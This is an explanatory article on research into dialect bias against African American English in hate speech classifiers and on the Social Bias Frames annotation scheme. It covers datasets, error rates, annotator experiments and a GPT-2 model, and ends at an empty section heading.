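# Dialect Bias in Hate Speech Detection and Social Bias Frames: Research at Ai2 and the University of Washington

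## How hate speech classifiers are built, and who studied their bias

Hate speech detection is the use of software to find posts that attack people as members of a group, for instance over race, religion or sexual orientation. Researchers usually treat it as part of toxic language detection, which also covers abuse and other offensive speech. The standard tool is a toxicity classifier, a model that learns from examples people have labelled and then gives a text a label or a score. Websites use these models because moderators cannot read everything. Attacks that the model misses stay up, and people whose harmless posts it flags may lose those posts and sometimes their accounts.

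*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed that the second kind of harm falls unevenly. Widely used datasets, and classifiers trained on them, mark African American English (AAE) as offensive more often than other English. Maarten Sap and Saadia Gabriel were then at the University of Washington, and Dallas Card was at Carnegie Mellon University. Yejin Choi and Noah A. Smith, who supervised Sap's doctorate, worked both at the University of Washington and at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory also in Seattle. An overlapping group, without Card but with Lianhui Qin (University of Washington and Ai2) and Dan Jurafsky (Stanford), soon proposed a richer way to annotate posts. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) records what a post implies about a group. Sap's CV lists an Ai2 internship in 2018 and 2019, a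 postdoctoral post there from 2021, and an assistant professorship at Carnegie Mellon from 2022. Sap still works part-time at Ai2, according to *Maarten Sap*, a profile published by the funder Schmidt Sciences.

### From a search term to a label

Toxic posts are rare. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, put abusive tweets at between 0.1 and 3 per cent of the total, depending on the label. Labelling random tweets would mean paying mostly for harmless ones, so dataset builders look for posts that are likely to be toxic, often by searching for words on a list. This can introduce bias before labelling begins, because a word that is an insult in one community may be ordinary talk in another, and the search returns both uses.

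Annotators, usually paid crowdworkers, then read the posts and pick a label for each. They usually see little besides the text, without the author, the addressee or earlier messages, so they rely on their own sense of what sounds rude. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) warn in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey of the field, that supplying this context is not a simple fix because it can also trigger an annotator's prejudices.

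Several people label each post, and the dataset records the majority's label. Garg and colleagues give the example of five annotators who split three to two. The dataset records "not hateful", although recording the 60–40 split would be more accurate. If the two outvoted annotators are the ones who know the dialect, the recorded label doesn't reflect their knowledge.

The last step is training, in which software adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions match the majority labels as closely as possible. In the simplest models, every word has a weight, and a word that appears mostly in posts labelled "offensive" gets a high one, whatever the writers meant by it. Researchers call this lexical bias. The usual accuracy test does not expose it, because developers test the model on posts that they held back from training but that annotators labelled in the same way. When the classifier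 repeats the annotators' mistakes, those predictions count as correct.

### Two Twitter datasets and a public scoring service

Much of the research on dialect bias relies on two collections of tweets. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built the older one for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for terms from HateBase, an online list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They then downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found (85.4 million tweets) and drew a random sample of 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers gave them a written definition and told them to consider the context instead of reacting to single words.

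The list was imprecise. It included "bird" and "charlie", which brought in innocent tweets. A majority of workers labelled only 5 per cent of the sample as hate speech, and they were unanimous on only 1.3 per cent. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that workers skimmed the tweets. For example, workers labelled as hate speech a tweet that asked why nobody was boycotting a sports team over its racist name.

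Their middle label, "offensive", is relevant to dialect. Earlier systems tended to treat any post with a slur or a curse as hate speech, and Davidson and colleagues pointed out that some African Americans use the word n\*gga in everyday talk online. The separate label kept many such tweets out of the hate speech class but still marked them as offensive. It covered about three quarters of the dataset, and the vote was not unanimous for roughly three in ten of those tweets.

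Founta and colleagues wanted to depend less on a word list. They collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream over eleven days in spring 2017, filtered out spam, retweets and anything not in English, and drew 87.5 per cent of their sample at random. The other 12.5 per cent, the "boosted" part, were tweets with strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. In trial rounds, workers could not distinguish offensive, abusive and aggressive language, so the researchers merged the three into one label, "abusive". Five workers then judged each tweet as abusive, hateful, spam or normal.

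Random sampling did not make this dataset neutral. The language filter was Twitter's own, and an earlier test had found that Twitter's software mistook AAE for a foreign language more often than it did white users' English, so some AAE probably never reached the annotators. The definition of abusive language included profanity that merely shows "intense emotion". Of the annotators, 48 per cent came from Venezuela and 9.8 per cent from the United States, so it is unlikely that many of them knew AAE well.

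The 2018 paper describes 80,000 tweets. The version that Sap and colleagues used in their 2019 study has about 100,000, with these labels:

| Dataset | Label | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | hate speech | 1,430 | 5.8% |
| | offensive | 19,190 | 77.4% |
| | neither | 4,163 | 16.8% |
| Founta and colleagues | hateful | 4,965 | 5.0% |
| | abusive | 27,150 | 27.2% |
| | spam | 14,030 | 14.0% |
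| | none | 53,851 | 53.9% |

In the 2018 paper, only 11 per cent of judgments were "abusive". Founta and colleagues had said they would add more boosted tweets, which would explain why that share later rose.

Perspective API is a prominent toxicity classifier outside research. Google's Jigsaw unit launched the free service in 2017 and will run it until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, call it perhaps the most widely used toxicity classifier in industry and name The New York Times among its users. It was built in the usual way, from comments that crowdworkers rated for toxicity without any information about the writer. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe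 a multilingual successor that reads text character by character, so scores from 2018 are weak evidence of how the current version behaves.

### African American English and the dialect estimator

AAE is a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary, spoken by millions of people in the United States. One of its best-known rules is that a bare "be" marks something habitual. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) gives the example "I be tripping bruh", which describes something that happens regularly, while "I'm tripping" would describe what is happening now. Someone who reads the first sentence as a mistaken version of the second misses this difference in meaning.

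Classifiers also have trouble with vocabulary. Many Black speakers can use n\*gga as a friendly form of address, though it remains offensive from an outsider. Sap and colleagues reported that in late 2018 Perspective gave the greeting "Wussup, n\*gga!" a toxicity score of 90 per cent and "What's up, bro!" a score of 7. Sap's doctoral dissertation, *Positive AI with Social Commonsense Models* (2021), compares a greeting nearly identical to the first, which scored 90.2, with the statement that gay people don't deserve equal rights, which scored 79.5.

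To find out whether such cases add up to a pattern, researchers need to know which of many thousands of tweets are in AAE. Twitter does not record its users' race, let alone their dialect. Blodgett and colleagues got round this with geography. They took 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million users had sent in 2013 with location data attached, and matched each to its census block group, an area of some 600 to 3,000 people. For every user they averaged the local population shares of four groups: white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. Then they fitted a model that holds one word distribution per group and treats each tweet as a mixture of the four. The fitting procedure goes through the tweets word by word, again and again, and reassigns each word to a group *k* with probability

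$$p(k) \propto \frac{N_{wk} + \beta/V}{N_k + \beta} \times \frac{N_{mk} + \alpha \pi_{uk}}{N_m + \alpha}$$

The first fraction measures how typical the word *w* is of group *k* across the whole collection. *N<sub>wk</sub>* is the number of times the procedure has assigned that word to the group, *N<sub>k</sub>* is the total number of words in the group, *V* is the size of the vocabulary, and β is a small correction for rare words. The second fraction measures how much of the message *m* already belongs to group *k*, adjusted towards π<sub>uk</sub>, the group's share of the population where user *u* tweets. The constant α sets the strength of that adjustment. Because the result depends on the words as well as the location, a person in a mostly Black neighbourhood who tweets in standard English can still get a low AAE probability.

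Two checks support the result. Of 31 spellings that linguists had linked to AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 leaned towards the Black-aligned word distribution. Habitual "be" was about twelve times as frequent in tweets by users the model classed as AAE writers as in tweets by users it classed as white-aligned. The model uses only single words, so this grammatical pattern is reasonably independent evidence.

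The estimator is still only a loose proxy for race. Census figures describe neighbourhoods, and Blodgett and colleagues themselves speak of a "rough proxy". Some African Americans don't use AAE, and some people who use it are not African American. Sap and colleagues checked the estimator against a survey in which Twitter users had stated their race, and found a correlation of 0.21 between AAE probability and being African American. Part of that weakness is to be expected, because many people use AAE in some tweets and not in others. Garg and colleagues also worry that an estimator trained on Twitter may reflect stereotypes about which words are "Black". They cite a dataset with a different source of racial information, in which n\*gga and b\*tch were more strongly associated with white users. These problems matter less for a study of dialect than for a study of race, but the two are easy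 to confuse.

### False positives and equality of opportunity

After sorting tweets by dialect, researchers can compare a classifier's error rates. The false positive rate is the share of texts the classifier flags among those that annotators did not label offensive. In an invented example, annotators find 800 of 1,000 AAE tweets inoffensive and the classifier flags 240 of those 800, a false positive rate of 30 per cent. Of 1,000 tweets in White-aligned English (wording typical of areas with mostly white residents), annotators find 900 inoffensive and the classifier flags 90 of those, a rate of 10 per cent. In this example, the classifier is three times as likely to flag an inoffensive tweet in AAE as one in White-aligned English.

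Such a gap violates a standard of fairness that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) set out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Among people who deserve the good outcome, they argue, the chance of getting it should not depend on the group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

Here *A* is the group, *Y* = 1 means the person deserves the good outcome, and *Ŷ* = 1 means the classifier grants it. Their main examples were loans, which should go to people who will repay. In moderation, the good outcome is to be left alone and inoffensive posts deserve it, so the rule requires equal false positive rates across groups. The classifier may still flag a larger share of one group's posts if a larger share of them is abusive.

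The problem with this criterion is that *Y* in a moderation dataset is only the annotators' opinion, whereas a bank eventually learns who repaid. Suppose that 100 of the 200 invented AAE tweets labelled "offensive" were friendly greetings that the annotators misread, and that the classifier flags all 100. The calculation counts them as successes, but counting them as errors would raise the false positive rate from 30 per cent to nearly 38. A classifier that reproduced the annotators' labels perfectly, including their prejudice, would satisfy the criterion. A gap in false positive rates is thus good evidence of a problem, but the absence of a gap is weak evidence that there is none.

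### Why dialect is harder than identity words

Before 2019, research on bias in toxicity classifiers had concentrated on words that name a group. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a study from Jigsaw, found that early models gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score because of their training data. The data came from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of comments overall. The researchers listed 51 identity terms, identified those that were overrepresented in toxic comments, and added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to balance the data. The resulting model was better at telling toxic from harmless sentences in an artificial test set, and it performed almost as well as before on ordinary comments. Later tests of Perspective's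 own model, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), showed that the method had reduced the bias without removing it.

That remedy does not carry over to dialect. Dixon and colleagues focused on the people a comment mentions, whereas dialect is a feature of how the commenter writes. AAE also can't be reduced to a list of 51 terms, because it involves spelling and grammar as well as vocabulary, and Wikipedia articles are a poor source of harmless examples.

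The labels are a bigger obstacle. Hardly any annotator would call "I am a gay man" toxic, so adding correctly labeled examples can fix the model. But annotators may mislabel a greeting in AAE as toxic, and collecting more labels in the same way would repeat the mistake. Sometimes no single label is right, because the same greeting can be friendly from one person and insulting from another. A classifier that receives only the text must give both the same score.

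## Labelled tweets and annotator experiments

### Dialect and the labels

Before training any model, Sap and colleagues ran the dialect estimator over the Davidson and Founta datasets and correlated each tweet's AAE probability with the label annotators had given it. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Dataset | Label | Correlation with AAE probability |
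|---|---|---|
| Davidson | hate speech | −0.057 |
| | offensive | 0.420 |
| | neither | −0.414 |
| Founta | hateful | 0.141 |
| | abusive | 0.355 |
| | spam | −0.102 |
| | none | −0.307 |

AAE is associated much more strongly with the labels for offensive or abusive language than with those for hate. Annotators of the Davidson dataset called AAE tweets offensive far more often than other tweets, but called them hate speech slightly less often. In the Founta dataset, the weak correlation between AAE and "hateful" depends on one reclaimed slur. When Sap and colleagues left out tweets containing n\*gga or n\*ggas, that correlation fell to 0.047, while the correlation with "abusive" rose to 0.376. They repeated this for every word in the vocabulary, and no other word made as much difference.

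The way the tweets were collected could produce the same pattern, so these figures alone don't show that annotators misread AAE. Every tweet in the Davidson dataset contains a term from HateBase, and some of those terms are harmless. If the listed terms typical of AAE were mostly curses and slurs, the AAE tweets in the dataset would be ruder than the rest, even if that isn't true of Twitter as a whole. Perfect annotators would then still produce a positive correlation.

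### High accuracy with many false positives

Next, Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset, using a small neural network that processes each tweet forwards and backwards. They held back 15 per cent of the tweets for testing. In preliminary trials, other types of model had produced the same findings.

| Trained on | Measure (%) | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | accuracy | 94.3 | 87.5 |
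| | wrongly "offensive" | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| | wrongly "hate speech" | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| | wrongly "neither" | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| Founta | accuracy | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| | wrongly "abusive" | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| | wrongly "hateful" | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| | wrongly "none" | 4.2 | 30.5 |

The Davidson classifier is more accurate on AAE than on White-aligned English, yet it flags almost half of the AAE tweets that annotators did not find offensive. This is possible because accuracy covers all tweets, whereas the false positive rate covers only those not labelled offensive, and this dataset has few such AAE tweets. The published rates imply that annotators labelled about 92 per cent of the AAE test tweets offensive. Of every 1,000 AAE test tweets, about 84 were not labelled offensive, and the classifier wrongly flagged 39 of them. It made 18 other mistakes and classified 943 tweets correctly. A model that labelled every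 AAE tweet offensive would have been right 92 per cent of the time, with a false positive rate of 100 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, the 46.3 per cent rate is based on few tweets. The test set had about 3,700 tweets, of which at most about 300 could be AAE tweets without the "offensive" label, and the real number was probably much lower. The exact rate is therefore less reliable than the direction of the bias, which also appears in the much larger Founta dataset.

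False negatives also favoured White-aligned English. Of the tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, the Founta classifier labelled 30.5 per cent of the White-aligned ones "none", compared with 4.2 per cent of those in AAE. The one exception to the pattern was in the Davidson dataset, where White-aligned tweets were more often wrongly labelled "hate speech".

### Ordinary tweets and the assumption of equal toxicity

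Because hate speech datasets are unusual, Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on ordinary tweets. One set came from the geotagged collection used to build the dialect estimator, and included only tweets that the estimator assigned to one dialect with a probability above 80 per cent. The other held 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey, including 3,184 white and 374 African American participants. The table gives the average probability that each classifier assigned to its main offensive label.

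| Label (%) | AAE | White-aligned English | African American authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "offensive" (Davidson) | 38.7 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 13.5 |
| "abusive" (Founta) | 24.6 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 7.4 |

The dialect estimator relies on a tweet's words, and some of the words it associates with AAE are also words that annotators mark as offensive. The gap between "AAE" and "White-aligned" tweets could therefore partly reflect whether tweets contain n\*gga. The survey data avoid this serious problem by using self-reported race, which does not depend on the estimator. The gap remains in these data, but shrinks from a factor of about two to about one and a half, as expected given the loose link between race and dialect.

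A second objection applies even to the survey data, because nobody had labelled these tweets and the researchers could not count errors. A higher score for one group is evidence of bias only if the groups' tweets are equally toxic on average. Sap and colleagues assume this in a footnote and add that testing it would require a deep understanding of norms around profanity. The assumption is easy to defend for hatred but harder for labels that cover swearing in general, because dialects can differ in how often their speakers swear and how offensive they find a swear word.

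Perspective API's toxicity scores correlated with AAE much more weakly in ordinary tweets than in the hate speech datasets. In December 2018 Sap and colleagues collected scores for both hate speech datasets and for 100,000 random tweets from each of the two ordinary collections. The correlation with AAE was 0.310 in the Davidson dataset and 0.453 in the Founta dataset. In the ordinary collections, the correlation was 0.056 with AAE and 0.042 with African American authorship. These two small correlations are statistically significant, but with 100,000 tweets almost any correlation would be.

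A correlation can make the gap between two groups look smaller than it is when one group is small. If African Americans wrote 9 per cent of the surveyed tweets, in line with their share of the participants, then the correlation of 0.042 corresponds to an average gap of about 0.15 standard deviations. This gap is small, and the greeting that Perspective scored at 90 per cent is not representative of its scores for tweets by Black authors. The problem seems to be concentrated in tweets with particular words, and researchers deliberately collect such tweets for hate speech datasets.

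### Five datasets and two keywords

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) reached similar results the same year in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, one of which came from earlier work led by Davidson. They selected users whose tweets scored, on average, at least 80 per cent for one group's language, which gave 1.1 million AAE tweets and 14.5 million White-aligned ones. They then drew repeated samples and compared how often each classifier gave each negative label to the two groups' tweets.

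In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifier chose the negative label more often for AAE tweets. One comparison showed no difference, and one went the other way, for a "racism" label that the model hardly ever used. The Davidson classifier had the widest gaps, labelling 17.3 per cent of AAE tweets offensive, against 6.5 per cent of White-aligned tweets. Annotators' expertise in prejudice evidently did not remove the gap, since the classifier trained on a dataset labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists still labelled AAE tweets sexist about twice as often as White-aligned tweets.

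The two studies agree, but their findings are not fully independent because they share two datasets and the dialect estimator. They also define bias differently. For Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, an unbiased classifier flags both groups at the same rate. Sap and colleagues apply equality of opportunity, which compares only false positive rates, to their test data. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) criticise this research for such differences in what counts as bias.

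Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tried to control for differences in vocabulary. The word n\*gga appeared in 2.25 per cent of AAE tweets and 0.15 per cent of White-aligned ones, so they repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained it. The Davidson classifier put nearly every tweet from either group into one of its two negative classes. It labelled AAE tweets "hate speech" somewhat less often than White-aligned ones (57.8 against 64.5 per cent) and "offensive" somewhat more often. Among tweets containing b\*tch, the Founta classifier labelled 7.4 per cent of AAE tweets and 2.7 per cent of White-aligned ones "hateful". When a tweet contains such a word, its dialect hardly affects whether the model flags it, but can affect which label it gets.

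By their figures, these two words can explain at most about a quarter of the gap between AAE and White-aligned tweets. At most 3.95 per cent of the AAE tweets contain either word, and at least 0.5 per cent of the White-aligned tweets do, so even if the Davidson classifier flags all of them, the words account for about 3.5 percentage points of difference. The full gap, with both negative labels added together, is 13.8 points. The rest must come from other words, other features of AAE or real differences in content, and Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber acknowledge that they cannot rule out differences in content.

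### Swear words or grammar

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022), Harris, Halevy and colleagues looked for the features responsible for the bias. They trained versions of BERT, a Google language model, on the Davidson and Founta datasets and applied them to 50,000 tweets with at least a 90 per cent probability of being in AAE. The version trained on the Davidson dataset classified 28.5 per cent of the tweets as offensive.

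From this collection, Harris and colleagues took roughly 6,000 tweets with swear words and substituted milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for n\*gga. The share that the Davidson version classified as offensive fell from 96.2 to 64.1 per cent, and the share that the Founta version classified as hateful fell from 27.9 to 5.5 per cent. To test grammar, they compiled lists of typical phrases in four categories, including habitual "be", "ain't" and double negatives. Tweets with these phrases were classified as offensive at rates between 25.4 and 28.7 per cent, about the same as the whole collection.

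Word choice clearly matters, but the test of grammar is weak. It compares AAE tweets with other AAE tweets, so it cannot show whether the same sentence would score lower in standard English, a comparison that Harris and colleagues leave to future work. The 64 per cent that stayed "offensive" is also hard to interpret, because in a manual check of 50 reworded tweets, only 78 per cent had lost all their swearing and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023), in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swear-word experiment and found an effect in the same direction, but its size depended heavily on the list of substitutes. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, used stricter controls, comparing six tools on four datasets while controlling for grammar, word categories and meaning, and still found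 bias in most of them.

If swearing accounts for much of the gap, whether the gap counts as bias depends on what a website bans. A children's forum that bans all profanity would be following its own rule if it blocked "I saw his ass yesterday". Blocking it would be a mistake on a site that bans only abuse, because the sentence insults nobody.

### Telling annotators the dialect

Of the work in the 2019 study, the priming experiment comes closest to identifying a cause. Sap and colleagues gave 1,351 tweets from the two datasets to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They collected five judgments per tweet in each of three conditions, with different workers in each. The control group saw only the tweet. The dialect group also saw the dialect that an AI system had detected, and the race group also saw the author's likely race. Workers answered "yes",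 "maybe" or "no" to whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

| "Yes" answers for AAE tweets (%) | Control | Dialect priming | Race priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone | 42.5 | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| Offensive to you | 26.9 | 23.2 | 18.0 |

Both kinds of priming made workers significantly less likely to rate a tweet as offensive to anyone, but only race priming made them significantly less likely to rate it as offensive to themselves. Workers therefore labelled the same tweets differently depending on what they believed about the speaker.

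Both priming conditions gave workers advice as well as information about the speaker. The instructions told them that "certain words are usually less toxic when used by a minority" and named n\*gga and the suffix "-ass" as harmless in AAE or from Black speakers. A worked example in the race condition marked a tweet with n\*gga as not toxic. Workers had therefore read the expected answer before they labelled tweets containing these words. A fourth group that saw the dialect without the advice would have made it possible to separate the effect of the information from that of the instructions.

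Sap and colleagues also acknowledge that about three quarters of the workers were white and that some may have answered leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. They reported results only for AAE tweets, so it is unclear whether the longer instructions made workers more lenient about all tweets. The 6,755 judgments in the race condition came from just 81 people, about 83 each. A simple t test treats all judgments as independent, so it makes such a result look more certain than it is.

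### Annotators' beliefs and race

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) did not find that Black annotators rated AAE as less offensive than white annotators did. They had expected this difference, which would follow if annotators mislabel AAE because they don't know the dialect. In their first study, 641 people in the United States rated the same 15 posts: five in AAE without swearing, five anti-Black posts in other varieties of English, and five that merely contained swear words. They also answered questions about their politics and beliefs. One scale measured racist beliefs with statements such as the claim that discrimination is no longer a problem.

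The higher people scored on racist beliefs, the less racist they rated the anti-Black posts. This correlation was strong (−0.574) and explained about a third of the variation in ratings. People with more racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.089 and explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. No belief was significantly associated with how offensive people found the AAE posts.

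Black and white participants did not differ significantly on the AAE posts either, with a gap of 0.14 standard deviations. Only about 83 participants were Black, so by a standard approximation the data are compatible with a gap of up to nearly 0.4 in the same direction or 0.1 in the opposite direction. The posts were also mild, so participants had little to disagree about.

A second study came closer to ordinary annotation. It had 173 participants, 571 posts and six ratings per post, and AAE posts could now contain swearing. Conservative participants rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. The link with conservatism was strongest for racism ratings of posts with n\*gga, with a coefficient of 0.465, compared with 0.206 for AAE posts in general. Participants' race again made no significant difference. Later authors have sometimes missed this. In *Two Contrasting Data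 Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) credit this research with showing that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate AAE as toxic, but the 2019 study did not compare annotators by race, and the final version of *Annotators with Attitudes* found no such difference.

Recruiting Black annotators may therefore not be enough to fix the labels, especially for reclaimed slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), including Saadia Gabriel from the 2019 study, asked six Black annotators about 100 posts containing forms of the n-word. The annotators' agreement was 0.06, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Six people recruited through a network of AI researchers don't represent Black Americans in general, but their disagreement shows that members of the same group can read the same post differently.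 Perspective's scores matched the annotators' answers better when the annotators imagined that the author was not Black.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had also asked whose judgments Perspective's scores resemble. For the anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. For AAE posts, the scores were slightly closer to white participants' ratings than to Black participants'. Both differences narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance and come from a table of 80 comparisons, so they are suggestive at best. There is firmer evidence that Perspective's scores for AAE posts were closer to the racism ratings of people who believe in one correct way to use English.

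### A rule or a personal view

When annotators disagree this much, a dataset's builders have to decide what the labels should record. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, and disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a written rule, so disagreement means that someone has misapplied the rule or that it is unclear.

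Three groups of 20 annotators labelled 200 posts from the Davidson dataset. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and any two members agreed 73.9 per cent of the time on average. The second group judged the posts against detailed guidelines and agreed 93.7 per cent of the time. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and agreed 72.5 per cent of the time, no more than the first group. The original Davidson annotators also worked from a definition without long guidelines, so their labels probably reflect personal opinion to a large extent.

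If so, the 46.3 per cent figure measures how often the classifier's label differed from the majority vote of a few crowdworkers. Other workers might well have voted differently, since the unprimed judgments in the 2019 experiment correlated at only 0.592 with the Davidson labels and 0.331 with the Founta labels. If the labels followed a written rule, a false positive would be an error in applying that rule. But the rule could be unfair even if annotators agreed on how to apply it. For example, they could apply a ban on every use of n\*gga almost perfectly, and it would mainly affect AAE speakers.

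A better rule would have to account for who is speaking to whom. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber ask what a moderator should do when a white user applies the word to a Black user. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues conclude that a single toxicity label is the wrong output in any case, and that an explanation of the bias a post implies would help human moderators more.

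## Social Bias Frames: writing down what a post implies

Most listeners will infer from the sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" that the speaker considers women less qualified, even though it contains no slur and makes no direct claim about women. Sap and colleagues begin *Social Bias Frames* with this example because a single toxicity label cannot record why the sentence is objectionable. They instead describe a post using seven variables. In the frame below, the group and the implied statement come from the paper, and the other five answers are illustrative.

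| Variable | Possible answers | Answer for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | yes, maybe, no | yes (illustrative) |
| Intent to offend | yes, probably, probably not, no | probably not (illustrative) |
| Lewdness | yes, maybe, no | no (illustrative) |
| Group implication | yes, no | yes (illustrative) |
| Targeted group | free text | women |
| Implied statement | free text | women are less qualified |
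| In-group language | yes, maybe, no | no (illustrative) |

Offensiveness covers rudeness, disrespect and toxicity, and annotators judge whether the post could offend anyone, not whether it offends them. Intent is the author's apparent motive, a separate variable because people can offend without meaning to. Lewdness means sexual references. Group implication distinguishes an insult to one person from an attack on a group. Annotators then name the targeted group and write the implied statement by completing a short sentence about it, such as "women are ...". In-group language records whether the author seems to belong to that group, since membership can change how people take a reclaimed slur or a self-deprecating joke.

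Annotators answer the first three questions for every post, and see the group question only if they find the post potentially offensive. If the post targets a group, they pick the group from a list or type it in, write two to four stereotypes about the group, and judge whether the post's author belongs to it. For a tweet that uses a swear word to praise a new music video, they answer only the first three questions, all with "no".

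Sap and colleagues chose this design because single labels risk discriminating against minorities, as the findings on dialect had shown, and because an explanation helps moderators and users understand why a post may do harm.

The frame only partly solves the first problem. Its first question is whether a post could offend anyone, so an annotator who misreads a friendly greeting in AAE will still mark it as offensive. But the annotator must then say which group the greeting attacks, and often there will be no plausible answer. A website that removed only attacks on groups would leave such a greeting up. A greeting with a reclaimed slur is harder, because an annotator may take it for an attack on Black people. In that case, the frame depends on its question about in-group language.

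### The Social Bias Inference Corpus

To train and test models, Sap and colleagues built the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), with 44,671 posts. About 16,000 come from Reddit, mostly from forums for deliberately offensive jokes, and about 12,000 from the extremist sites Gab and Stormfront and two banned Reddit forums. The remaining 16,700 are tweets, most of which Sap and colleagues took from the Davidson and Founta datasets and annotated again. A third of SBIC therefore comes from the same search terms and filters as the datasets in the 2019 study.

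Three crowdworkers in the United States or Canada annotated each post. This produced 147,139 structured annotations, covering 1,414 groups and 34,333 different pairs of a group and an implied statement. The workers were 82 per cent white and 4 per cent Black.

Sap and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α (0 for chance, 1 for perfect). It was 0.51 for offensiveness, 0.48 for group implication and 0.46 for intent, but only 0.17 for in-group language. Workers gave the same answer about in-group language 94 per cent of the time, but they answered "yes" in only 4.6 per cent of cases, and two people who said "yes" at random that often would agree about 91 per cent of the time. In-group language is the most important variable in the frame for reclaimed words, and its labels are the least reliable.

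AAE is also scarce in the corpus. The dialect estimator classed 78 per cent of the posts as White-aligned English and detected signs of AAE in fewer than 10 per cent. Sap and colleagues warn that their own labels may contain dialect bias and that developers should consider this before deploying models trained on them.

### Training GPT-2 to write a frame

Sap and colleagues turned each frame into a line of text, so that a language model could learn to continue a post with its frame. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019 and which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The line starts with the post. Four special tokens follow, giving yes-or-no answers for lewdness, offensiveness, intent and group implication. Then come the name of the group, the implied statement and a last token for in-group language. Training minimises

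$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p(w_i \mid w_0, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token *w<sub>i</sub>* after seeing all the earlier ones. The higher these probabilities, the lower the loss. Fields that don't apply, such as the group in a harmless post, add nothing to it.

Each token GPT-2 generates can depend only on the tokens before it. The model predicts whether a post is offensive before it generates the post's implication, so the implication cannot affect that prediction.

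On the test posts, the model had these results:

| Variable | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 89.8 | 70.2 | 78.8 |
| Intent to offend | 90.8 | 69.2 | 78.6 |
| Lewdness | 84.5 | 77.3 | 80.7 |
| Group implication | 70.5 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| In-group language | – | – | – |

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that match the annotators' answers, recall is the share of the annotators' "yes" answers that the model finds, and F1 combines the two. For group implication, 66.6 per cent of the cases in the development set, which the researchers used to choose settings, were positive. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore have had an F1 of about 80 there, higher than GPT-2's 66.9.

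GPT-2 never predicted in-group language on the test set. On the development set, its F1 was only 24.0 because it found just 14 per cent of the positive cases. A moderation tool built on this model would have missed nearly all the posts this variable is meant to identify.

GPT-2 usually named the right group, but its implied statements were often stereotypes that had little to do with the post. One post mocked an election victory by Hamas as the last vote Gaza would get. Annotators wrote that Muslims are authoritarian, while GPT-2 wrote that Muslims are terrorists. In a joke about a Black pupil who misses the bin with a paper ball, annotators saw the stereotype that Black men should be good at basketball. GPT-2 wrote that Black people are trash, apparently because the post contained the word "trash". It did better when the post and the implication shared many words, as with an insult that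 called liberals stupid. Sap and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it was.

### Machine-written hate and added context

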